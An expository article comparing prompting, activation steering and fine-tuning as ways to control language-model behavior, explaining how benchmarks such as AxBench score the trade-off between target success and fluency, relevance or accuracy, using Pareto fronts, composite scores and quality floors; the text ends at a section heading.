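# Comparing Prompting, Activation Steering and Fine-Tuning When Behavior Control Costs Fluency and Capability

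## What is being compared, and why there is often no single winner

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers often want to change how an existing model behaves, for example to make it refuse dangerous requests, write more politely, or give its final answer in a fixed format. They can change the text that goes into the model (prompting), the numbers it computes while it runs (activation steering), or the weights it learned in training (fine-tuning). All three methods work to some degree, but they can also make the model's answers worse. A model pushed hard toward a topic may mention it in every sentence while also repeating itself, losing track of the question, or getting simple arithmetic wrong.

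That damage makes the methods hard to rank. One method may produce more of the wanted behavior while another produces better prose, and most methods have a setting that trades one for the other. Published comparisons handle this trade-off in quite different ways, and the ranking can depend on which way is used.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

Prompting adds text to the input without changing the model itself. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, gives the example of putting the instruction "when answering, always mention golden gate bridge" before the user's message. The method needs no training or technical skill, but *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) points out that results vary with the prompt's phrasing and the order of any examples in it. A later message can also override the instruction, which *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) gives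 as one reason to look for alternatives.

Activation steering works on the model's internal state. For every token, each layer of the network computes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers that later layers read and update. Steering adds a fixed vector to that state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the state at a chosen layer, v is a direction that corresponds to the target behavior, and α is the steering strength, which papers also call the factor or coefficient. Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a negative α steers it away from the behavior.

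The most common recipe for v is a difference of means. The experimenter collects texts that show the behavior and texts that do not, runs the model on both groups, records the state h at one layer, averages within each group, and subtracts:

v = (mean of h over texts with the behavior) − (mean of h over texts without it)

If the states had only two numbers each, and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), then v would be (2, 0). Steering a state of (2, 4) at strength 0.5 would move it to (3, 4). The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common but keeps any unintended differences between them, which is one way steering can cause side effects. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers all three families, built each vector from 144 examples, half with the target concept and half without. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used matched pairs of opposite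 answers to the same prompt and averaged the differences, which is equivalent to subtracting the averages of two equal-sized groups. More elaborate methods learn v by training, or let the strength vary from token to token.

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the wanted behavior, so that the weights themselves change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. A cheaper version, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, an adapter, made from two thin matrices:

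W′ = W + BA

A rank-4 adapter for a square matrix with 4,096 rows has 32,768 entries, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

The families are less separate than their names suggest. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write weight updates and steering in one formula. A layer that normally computes Wh + b computes instead

(W + mΔW)h + (b + mΔb)

where m is a common multiplier. Steering changes only the constant term b, so it adds the same push whatever the input. LoRA changes W, so the size and direction of its push depend on the state h. Prompting fits the picture less directly, since it adds new tokens for later ones to draw on and leaves the computation alone. Even so, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, proved that, under certain conditions, altering the state of one existing token can reproduce exactly what one added prompt token does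 to the output of an attention head, the component through which a token draws on earlier ones. The proof holds the rest of the context fixed and covers a single layer, so it does not make prompting and steering equivalent over a whole answer. It does make it reasonable to put them on the same axes.

### What the experiments measure

The first axis is target success, meaning how strongly or how often the output shows the behavior the intervention is meant to produce. In AXBENCH, a second language model, called an LLM judge, scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it contains the target concept. Other experiments count refusals or check whether a final answer has the required format.

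Everything else on the list is a possible side effect, meaning an unintended change. Fluency is whether the text reads naturally. Relevance is whether it still addresses the instruction. General ability includes knowledge and reasoning, and experimenters usually test it with standard question sets such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Safety includes whether the model now complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. Of the works discussed here, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures the widest range of side effects, with eleven measures that include mathematics, social bias and truthfulness.

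An experiment's result can depend on which measures it leaves out. Many steering papers check quality with perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, argue that text stuck in a loop therefore scores well, while fluent text in an unusual style scores badly. They also consider MMLU a poor check on changes of style or persona, because multiple-choice answers reveal little about how a model writes. Good scores on some ability tests also don't guarantee good scores on others. Raj chose steering strengths that kept losses on MMLU and two similar tests within three percentage points, then tried the same settings on grade-school mathematics. Accuracy fell by about ten points on average, although only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear drop individually.

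Almost all of this evidence comes from small open models. Much of the literature uses models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, with some tests on models with tens of billions. Macocco and colleagues test models as small as 0.6 billion, and Zhu and Zhu test models as large as 32 billion. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, and model size seems to affect the results. In AXBENCH, prompting scored much higher on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the 2-billion one, while the other methods changed far less. Macocco and colleagues found that steering became less effective as models grew. The rankings may therefore not hold for the largest models.

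### Every method has a dial

Steering has an obvious setting to adjust, its strength α. If α is too small, the behavior does not change, and if it is too large, performance degrades (*Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, 2026). Wu and colleagues found that raising the strength made answers less relevant for every steering method they tried. Yang and colleagues ran most of their steering methods at 14 strengths.

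However, a steering strength of 1 may be a small change at one layer and a very large one at another, because the states differ in size. Raj therefore reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the state it is added to. Steering also involves other choices, such as which layer to change and for how long. Zhu and Zhu compared steering every token with steering only the last token of the prompt, and found that steering only the last token often kept most of the control while reducing ability less.

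A prompt has no such number, but its wording can vary. Macocco and colleagues wrote ten templates for introducing a concept and drew from them at random. Yang and colleagues separately evaluated prompts that another language model wrote for each concept and a fixed sentence with the concept's name filled in. These are two settings of the same method, and their scores differed noticeably.

Developers can adjust the strength of fine-tuning in several ways during training, most simply by changing the number of steps; Macocco and colleagues stopped at 30. Sources disagree on whether the strength can also be adjusted afterward. *LARA* (2026), which proposes a different kind of adapter, describes an applied LoRA update as having a fixed size when the model runs. But in *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) multiply their LoRA adapters by a scale after training. The LoRA formula supports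 rescaling, since the update BA can be multiplied by a number m before it is added to the weights W, giving W + mBA. This requires keeping the adapter separate or merging it again at each new scale. Xu and colleagues varied m for LoRA, direct weight updates and steering vectors, and found similar curves for all three. The pull toward the target concept first grew with m and then leveled off, while the ability to produce a coherent, valid answer was highest near m = 0 and declined as m moved away from 0.

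One remaining difference is how the scale is chosen. A trained adapter has a natural scale of 1, the scale used in training, but a difference of means has no natural scale, so the experimenter must search for a good value. Lowet and Kurzeja settled on 0.3 for theirs.

Many experiments nevertheless test a range of settings for steering but only one each for prompting and fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues do this, as do Wu and colleagues, who note that steering strength is not a parameter of those baselines. This difference is more a convention of the experiments than a property of the methods, and it gives steering more chances to reach a good combination of scores.

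An operating point is one fully specified setting of a method, together with its scores on every objective. Prompting, steering and fine-tuning are each a set of operating points, so we cannot rank them as if each were a single point.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

Some pairs of operating points are easy to rank. If higher scores are better on every objective, point A dominates point B when A scores at least as high on all of them and strictly higher on at least one. Someone who cares only about those objectives then has no reason to choose B over A. If A scores higher on one objective and B on another, neither dominates, and they can't be ranked until someone decides how much of one objective is worth giving up for the other.

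The Pareto front of a set consists of the points that no other point in the set dominates. One can draw a front for a single method or for several pooled together.

Dominance also applies to whole methods. Here, method A dominates method B if, for every operating point of B, A has a point that dominates it. If neither method dominates the other, the two are incomparable as sets. The condition is demanding, and adding objectives makes it harder to meet, because a point no longer dominates another if the other does better on even one added measure.

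The discussion below uses a small example with invented scores from 0 to 1. "Quality" combines all the side effects into one number.

| Point | Method | Target success | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Prompting | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| S1 | Steering, low strength | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| S2 | Steering, medium strength | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| S3 | Steering, high strength | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| F1 | Fine-tuning, light | 0.65 | 0.85 |
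| F2 | Fine-tuning, heavy | 0.75 | 0.60 |

On a chart with target success on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical axis, S1 is farthest left. P is higher and farther right, so it dominates S1. From P, the order is F1, S2, F2 and S3, each farther right and lower than the one before, with S3 far below the rest. None of the five points from P to S3 dominates another, and together they form the pooled Pareto front. S1 is still on steering's own front because its quality is higher than that of S2 and S3.

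No family dominates another. P dominates S1, but it has lower target success than S2, S3 and both fine-tuning points. The fine-tuning points have lower quality than P, and they alternate with S2 and S3 along the staircase.

Real measurements can show a similar pattern. The scores below come from Yang and colleagues, who tested a 2-billion-parameter model on English instructions and averaged the results over 50 concepts. Each score is on a scale from 0 to 2, and changes are relative to the unmodified model. *Steer Like the LLM* introduced A-PSR, a trained form of steering that acts at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token.

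| Method | Gain in target success | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| Prompt with one fixed sentence | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| Difference of means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

Among the tailored prompt, LoRA and A-PSR, none dominates another, because each gains more than the one before and also loses more. The tailored prompt does dominate the difference-of-means vector, with three times the gain and smaller losses on both counts, and it also dominates the fixed sentence. Testing only the fixed sentence would have made prompting look considerably worse.

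The better method also depends on the task. In Zhu and Zhu's experiments, prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxing the final answer to a math problem, while steering gave stronger control over safety and over writing that answer in plain text. They suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, so prompting for plain text has to work against that tendency. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that steering can match or beat prompting when the target is a broad trait, but falls well behind when the target is specified in finer detail.

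### Better everywhere, better for a need, or a better range

People who ask which method is better may have any of three questions in mind, and the same data can answer them differently.

One method is better everywhere if its whole set of operating points dominates the other method's set. In the running example, no family dominates another. The scores alone are therefore not enough to choose between them, but this does not mean the methods are equally good.

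We can say which method is better for a need only once someone has specified that need. A developer who needs target success of at least 0.85 can use only S3, despite its poor quality. A developer who needs quality of at least 0.90 should use P. Both choices are correct, but neither shows which method would suit the other developer.

Someone who does not yet know what they need, or who expects needs to vary between users, will care which method offers the better range of options. In the example, steering covers target success from 0.50 to 0.90, while prompting offers one very good point. Deciding which is better requires a rule for weighing the breadth of the range against the quality of its points. One such rule is hypervolume, the area that a set of points covers on the chart.

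Yang and colleagues found that no steering method they tested achieved higher target success than the tailored prompt without also causing greater side effects on their combined measure. They still consider steering valuable because adjusting its strength makes more operating points with high target success available. These conclusions are compatible because steering can widen the range of options without dominating the prompt. A developer still needs to know which point to use for a particular application.

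## Experiments that score each method at one setting

The most direct way to compare methods is to score each one at a single setting and rank the scores. When there are several measures, the experimenter usually combines them into one composite score. The resulting ranking is easy to read and cite, but a different setting or a different way of combining the measures can change which method ranks first.

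### How AxBench scores an answer

Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025. It is a common reference for this kind of comparison, and several later papers reuse its concepts, judge or scoring rule. It covers the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model family from Google. The steering methods act at one layer at a time, either layer 10 or 20 in the smaller model and either layer 20 or 31 in the larger one. Each of these four layers has its own list of 500 concepts, written as short descriptions such as "References to rental services and associated equipment" or "Biographical information about a person".

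The descriptions come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few "features" from a list of many thousands. Each feature has a direction, which can serve as a steering vector, and a language model writes a label for what the feature seems to represent. Wu and colleagues used these labels as their concepts so that they could compare sparse autoencoders with other methods on concepts for which the autoencoders supposedly already had a feature.

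For each concept, they sampled ten ordinary instructions, and the model wrote up to 128 tokens in answer to each. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then gave every answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2. One rating is for how well the answer incorporates the concept, one for whether it relates to the instruction, and one for fluency. Each rating uses a separate prompt with only the necessary information, so the fluency judge never sees the instruction or the concept. A single combined prompt had worked badly, because the judge tended to overlook a missing concept when the answer followed the instruction. (The judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, as Yang and colleagues note in reusing it.)

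The score for one answer is the harmonic mean of its ratings:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

Here C is the concept rating, R is relevance and F is fluency. If any of them is 0, the score is 0. Because the ratings are whole numbers, only five scores are possible:

| Ratings, in any order | Harmonic mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
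| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.33 |

Wu and colleagues give examples of rated answers to a request to explain natural selection, with positive sentiment as the target concept. The prompted model compared evolution to an artist patiently carving a sculpture. Its answer was rated 1 for concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. A model steered with a sparse autoencoder wrote that natural selection "was a resounding success", as if describing a well-attended event. Its answer was rated 1 for concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2. A weakly steered model gave a sensible explanation using children in a playground, but its answer scored 0 overall because the judge found no positive sentiment in it.

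Wu and colleagues also used this composite score to choose the steering strength. They ran each steering method at 14 strengths. For each method on each concept, they picked the strength that scored highest on five of the ten instructions and reported its score on the other five. Prompting and fine-tuning produced one answer per test instruction. Having 14 strengths to choose from helps steering less than it seems to, because each strength is judged on only five answers and an unlucky choice lowers the reported score.

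### The ranking and how it has changed

The prompting baseline was fairly strong because a language model wrote a tailored prompt for each concept, sometimes with examples. The experimenters fine-tuned on the training answers that contained the concept, using either full fine-tuning, LoRA, or LoReFT, which trains small edits to the model's internal states. The steering methods included difference of means, sparse autoencoder features, and ReFT-r1, a new method that trains one direction both to detect a concept and to produce it.

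| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | not tested | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

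Prompting had the best average score, followed by fine-tuning, although prompting and LoReFT were almost level on the smaller model, which has 2 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues tested full fine-tuning on just 20 concepts because it takes so much compute, so its scores are less certain. LoReFT counts as fine-tuning here, although it doesn't change the original weights. If it counted as steering, steering would be roughly level with prompting on the smaller model.

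Under this scoring rule, any answer that avoids a zero scores between 1 and 2, so the share of such answers must lie between half the average score and the average itself. At layer 20 of the smaller model, that share is between 9% and 18% for the difference of means, and between 37% and 73% for prompting. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how often a method avoids failing completely on any of the three counts, and to a lesser extent how good the successful answers were.

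Later methods have outscored prompting on the same test. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept and the model's state. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLAS, which replaces the single added vector with three small learned steps, each of which depends on the current state and the description. Both methods can also steer toward concepts absent from their training data. All the scores below are for layer 20.

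| Method | 2B, concepts seen in training | 2B, new concepts | 9B, concepts seen in training | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

HyperSteer is slightly ahead of prompting on familiar concepts and clearly behind on new ones. FLAS is ahead in every column, and Jin and colleagues used the same strength for every concept, so its lead cannot come from tuning the strength to each concept. The lead over prompting on new concepts is large for the smaller model but only 0.022 for the larger one. FLAS also needs much more preparation than a prompt. It was trained on about 16,000 concepts, and in tests with smaller training sets, it overtook prompting only once the set reached somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. *Steer Like the LLM* also reports results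 that compare favorably with prompting on AxBench, using steering that imitates the effect of a prompt.

Older methods' scores can improve just as much. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.914 for LoRA on the 2-billion-parameter model, compared with about 0.64 in AxBench's original table. The experimenters tried four learning rates and, for each concept, used the one that worked best on the other 499. The improvement of about 0.27 is three times the gap between LoRA and prompting at layer 20 in the original table. This doesn't prove that LoRA beats prompting, because nobody tuned the prompts as carefully. But AxBench's low LoRA score reflects only one training recipe, so it didn't justify the general conclusion that prompting beats fine-tuning.

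### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders did so badly in AxBench that the paper's subtitle singles them out. In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen argued that the test had underrated sparse autoencoders. They suspected that inaccurate feature labels were the cause. If a feature labeled "rental services" represents something else, steering with it will fail on the judge's concept rating even if the feature has a strong and consistent effect.

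They therefore made new labels from human data. Users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen ran posts from 11 of these sites through the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive elsewhere. They dropped rare tags, as well as features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They steered at layers 17 and 32, testing 20 strengths for each feature on 20 instructions.

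With the new labels, features from several of the sites scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. On the larger model, LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580, roughly three to four times the original sparse autoencoder scores of 0.191 and 0.140. The features still scored below prompting. The reply's full title says that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", which is stronger than the reply's finding that they come close to one.

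The improvement probably came from the labels or the selection of features, since the steering setup fairly clearly did not cause it. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for all features and present their own feature-by-feature choice as a correction, but Wu and colleagues state that they also selected the strength separately for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also hold a feature at a fixed value, whereas the main AxBench results add its direction to the state. When Wu and colleagues tried fixing the value, their average score roughly halved. The strongest evidence is that Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with the original labels in their own setup and got results largely consistent with AxBench's.

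Selection matters a good deal, because the chosen features steered better than random ones even with their original labels. Better labels therefore account for only part of the gain. Wu and colleagues had also tried to fix bad matches by searching for the feature that best detected each concept in their training examples, but this did not help. They started with a concept and had to find a feature for it, however poor the best candidate was, while Jørgensen and Hansen could start with the features, keep the 50 clearest matches and discard the rest. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that some features steer well toward what they represent, but a developer who wants a particular behavior has the harder task of finding a feature for it, as Wu and colleagues did.

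Another weakness is that the reply compares the new sparse autoencoder scores with LoRA's old ones, which came from other concepts and other layers. Prompting also scored better with the new labels, possibly because "baseball" is easier to understand than a machine-written description of a feature, and LoRA might have improved too. The method did not transfer easily to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer well with the sparse autoencoders available for it.

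A benchmark score therefore depends on the concept list, the labels and the tuning procedure as well as the method. Fixing these makes scores comparable between papers, but any peculiarity of the concept list then affects every ranking. For example, some AxBench concepts concern punctuation or function words. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) excludes such concepts from a human rating study because successful steering toward them looks the same as broken text.

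The score for difference of means can depend heavily on the list of target behaviors. The method is near the bottom in AxBench, but in *CLaS-Bench* (2026), where the target is to answer in one of 32 languages, it scored 84.5 out of 100 on Llama 3.1 8B, against about 67 for each of two prompts. *CLaS-Bench* computed its vectors from 10 million tokens per language, far more text than AxBench's 144 examples, and its prompts were single sentences such as "Respond in German". Steering still failed in some languages, such as Tibetan, where it scored 8.5 and the better prompt scored 38.2. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* rates answers from 0 to 4. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, difference of means averaged 2.76 there when the target was a broad trait and 0.07 when it was a specific wording. A list with more broad traits would have given steering a much higher average.

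### More control, fewer correct answers

None of AxBench's three ratings checks whether an answer is correct. The relevance judge considers only the topic, so a fluent wrong answer can earn full marks. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured correctness directly. They took 171 MMLU questions, three from each of the 57 subjects, and asked Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to reason step by step before choosing an answer. They also asked the models to do this in one of 14 ways, such as being funny, concise, empathetic or misleading.

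Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer, a steering tool from Goodfire. It takes a request in plain language, generates examples that do and don't show the requested behavior, finds sparse autoencoder features that separate them, and chooses a value for each feature. The researchers compared it with putting the request in the prompt, with using both, and with using neither. GPT-4o-mini rated behavior and coherence from 1 to 5.

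| Model and measure | No request | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, behavior | 2.782 | 2.981 | 3.338 | 3.860 |
| 8B, coherence | 4.568 | 4.625 | 2.241 | 2.524 |
| 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B, behavior | 3.089 | 3.108 | 3.571 | 3.333 |
| 70B, coherence | 4.945 | 4.945 | 3.894 | 4.413 |
| 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested behavior than prompting on both models, but accuracy fell from 66% to 46% on the smaller model and from 87% to 73% on the larger. Some of this drop may come from missing answer tags, because an answer without the required tag counted as wrong. But less coherent answers also tended to be less accurate. Those with a coherence rating near 1 were correct about a third of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for those rated 5.

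Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance, but prompting barely changed the behavior. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it raised the average rating by only 0.02 points compared with making no request, and preserving accuracy is easy when the behavior changes so little. The gain was small partly because exam questions already call for some of the 14 manners. Answers were rated 4.9 for professionalism without any request, which left little room for improvement. Traits such as humor, which started at 1.0, provide a better test. Auto Steer typically raised these traits to between 4 and 5, but it also did the most damage there. Steering for humor left the 8-billion-parameter model with 32% accuracy, and steering for an educational manner left it with 25%, about what guessing would achieve with four options.

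Prompting dominates making no request on both models. On the 8-billion model, using both methods dominates Auto Steer alone, since it scores higher on all three measures. Neither prompting nor the combination dominates the other. Auto Steer ran at its default strength, so these comparisons hold only for the points tested. The default is a reasonable test of what a typical user would get, but a lower strength might have kept most of the humor while reducing accuracy much less. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge that the default may also be a stronger intervention in one model than in the other, so the smaller drop on the 70-billion model is weak evidence that larger models tolerate steering better.

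### What a composite score trades

Composite scores can rank two methods when neither dominates the other, and they make it practical to choose automatically among 14 strengths for each of 500 concepts. The harmonic mean also penalizes a method that fails on one measure. If a model ignores the requested concept but gives a fluent, relevant answer, its ratings are 0, 2 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 0. A plain average would be 1.33, higher than the score for an answer rated 1 on everything, so a method could often score best by leaving the model's behavior unchanged.

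Every composite score trades its objectives against each other at some rate, which the experimenter sets, knowingly or not, by choosing the formula. This choice matters a lot in the running example, where the last column gives target success a weight of 0.7 and quality a weight of 0.3.

| Point | Target success | Quality | Harmonic mean | Plain average | 0.7/0.3 weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
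| P | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.735 | **0.775** | 0.705 |
| S1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.643 | 0.700 | 0.620 |
| S2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| S3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.450 | 0.600 | **0.720** |
| F1 | 0.65 | 0.85 | **0.737** | 0.750 | 0.710 |
| F2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.675 | 0.705 |

If each method is compared at its best operating point, fine-tuning wins by the harmonic mean, prompting by the plain average, and steering by the weighted average, all from the same scores. Steering's best operating point also changes, from S2 under the harmonic mean to S3 under the weighted average, and S3 has the worst quality in the table.

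Under the plain average, 0.1 of target success is worth 0.1 of quality. Under the 0.7/0.3 weighting, it is worth about 2.3 times as much. Moving from F1 to S3 gains 0.25 of success and loses 0.55 of quality, a ratio of 2.2, so the weighted average narrowly favors the move. The ranking is very sensitive to the weight on success. P wins for any weight below 0.667, F1 wins between 0.667 and 0.6875, and S3 wins above that. Few developers could say whether their own weight was 0.65 or 0.70.

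The harmonic mean has no fixed exchange rate. For target success x and quality y it equals 2xy/(x + y). Its rate of change is 2y²/(x + y)² with respect to x and 2x²/(x + y)² with respect to y, so a small gain in success is worth

(y/x)²

times the same gain in quality. At P, this is (0.95/0.60)², or about 2.5. At S2, where the scores are equal, it is 1. At S3, it is one ninth. The formula always values whichever score is lower, which is often sensible, but it is still a judgment about what matters. A developer of a safety filter may care far more about target success than about style even when success is already high.

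The choice of objectives matters as much as the formula. If we rescale the 8-billion results of Sprejer and colleagues so that every measure runs from 0 to 1, the harmonic mean of behavior and accuracy is 0.57 for prompting and 0.61 for prompting combined with Auto Steer. Adding coherence as a third objective reverses the order, with prompting at 0.65 and the combination at 0.51. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* contains a similar reversal. For broad sentiment targets on the 9-billion Gemma model, a trained steering vector called RePS had a concept rating of 3.27, against 2.97 for a prompt with three examples. But the harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency was 3.35 for the prompt and 3.21 for RePS.

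The zero rule makes the harmonic mean even harsher. When the other two ratings are 2, raising the third from 0 to 1 adds 1.5 to the score, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.5. This is reasonable when the zero is deserved. In an example from Jørgensen and Hansen, a model steered toward China answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending the Forbidden City. The answer got 0 for relevance, so it scored 0 overall despite a perfect concept rating. But the rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Another model, steered toward ornithology, described Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave this 0 for concept, so the answer scored 0 overall. A concept rating of 1 would have raised its overall score to 1.

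Papers that report a "harmonic mean" can also differ in the order of averaging, which can change the score. AxBench computes a harmonic mean for each answer and then averages those. *CLaS-Bench* first averages each measure over all the answers and then takes one harmonic mean. If a model answers half the questions in the right language but with nonsense, and the other half sensibly but in the wrong language, both of its averages are 0.5, so the *CLaS-Bench* formula gives 0.5. Scoring answer by answer gives 0, because every answer fails on one of the measures. The answer-by-answer score is never higher than the other, and the gap grows when a method succeeds on different measures in different answers.

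Weighted averages can also miss a useful point whatever the weights. In the running example, S2 is on the pooled Pareto front, but P, F1 or S3 scores higher under every weighting of success and quality, because the front curves inward at S2. Yet S2 is the only point that meets the requirements of a developer who needs at least 0.70 on both objectives.

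## Experiments that fix a quality floor or a damage budget

A developer who knows how much quality an application needs can discard every setting below that level and choose the remaining setting with the highest target success, without combining the scores. The limit may be a floor, such as a fluency rating of at least 85 out of 100, or a damage budget, such as a loss of at most three percentage points on an exam compared with the unmodified model. An experimenter can instead hold target success at one level and compare the damage.

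### How the floor decides the winner

The table below shows the highest target success that each method in the running example offers at five quality floors.

| Quality floor | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | none | Prompting |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | Fine-tuning |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | Steering |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | Fine-tuning |
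| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | Steering |

Lowering the floor from 0.90 to 0.30 changes the winner four times. Every point on the pooled Pareto front wins at some floor, including S2, which no weighted average could select. This helps a developer who has a real requirement, because a floor can select any useful setting. But it also means that readers can infer little from a result at one floor about the result at the next lower one.

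Someone who had already seen the scores could choose a floor that favors a particular method. For example, steering wins at a floor of 0.65, but it wins only for floors above 0.60 and up to 0.70. The experimenter should therefore base the floor on something independent of the results, such as the quality of the system the developer already runs, and write the floor down before scoring anything.

The spacing of the tested settings can also affect which method wins. At a floor of 0.65, steering wins with S2, which has a quality of 0.70. A slightly stronger setting might have had a quality of exactly 0.65 and more target success. Linear interpolation between neighboring points gives a target success of 0.725 for steering and 0.73 for fine-tuning at that quality, so fine-tuning narrowly wins. These are estimates for untested settings, but they make the comparison depend less on which strengths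 were tested.

Experiments usually apply the quality floor to an average, so some answers can still be very bad. If nine answers in ten score 95 for fluency and the tenth is gibberish that scores 0, the average is 85.5, which passes a floor of 85. A developer who can't accept one garbled answer in ten also needs to limit the share of bad answers.

### Matching the coherence of a prompt

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte tested steering toward three unwanted traits: evil, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and hallucination (making things up). LLM judges rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte then compared trait scores at two levels of average coherence, 80 and the level that prompting had reached on the same model.

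They used binary search to find the steering strength, between 0 and 10, at which the answers met the target coherence. At each step they tested the midpoint of the range, then kept the upper half if the answers were more coherent than the target and the lower half otherwise. Finally, they interpolated the trait score between the results with coherence just above and just below the target.

The table gives the trait scores for two of the three models. S-PSR is the single-layer version of A-PSR, and the constant vector is a trained vector that acts at every layer with the same strength for each token.

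| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, coherence 80 | Llama 3.1 8B, prompting's coherence | Qwen2.5 7B, coherence 80 | Qwen2.5 7B, prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 49.8 | 30.2 | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| S-PSR | 98.8 | 74.7 | 83.3 | 60.9 |
| Constant vector, all layers | 98.9 | 91.3 | 96.1 | 83.6 |
| A-PSR | 99.2 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | – | 95.7 | – | 71.6 |

On the Llama model, S-PSR scores almost as high as A-PSR at a coherence floor of 80, because both are close to the maximum score. When the floor is raised to prompting's coherence, A-PSR leads by about 22 points. This second floor must be above 80, since every steering score drops so far. A floor that is too easy to meet can therefore hide large differences between methods.

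The choice of coherence level also affects the comparison with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that S-PSR at coherence 80 has a higher trait score than prompting on both of these models. However, the steered text at that level is less coherent than the prompted text. In the fairer comparison, at equal coherence, prompting beats S-PSR by 21 points on Llama and 11 on Qwen. A-PSR still beats prompting at equal coherence, but by only about one point on the two Llama models and 12 on Qwen.

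The coherence of prompted answers is a sensible quality floor, since a developer could always use the prompt instead, but a differently worded prompt would set a different floor. The coherence rating also overlaps with one of the target traits, hallucination, because the judge's instructions reserve the top mark for answers with no hallucinations. For that trait, the floor may partly limit the behavior it is supposed to leave unrestricted.

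Matching coherence exactly is slightly different from setting a floor. When the strength is too high, some methods lose coherence and also show less of the trait. A developer with a coherence floor of 80 would choose a milder setting that scores better on both, but a comparison at exactly 80 uses the worse setting.

### What happens when the gate moves

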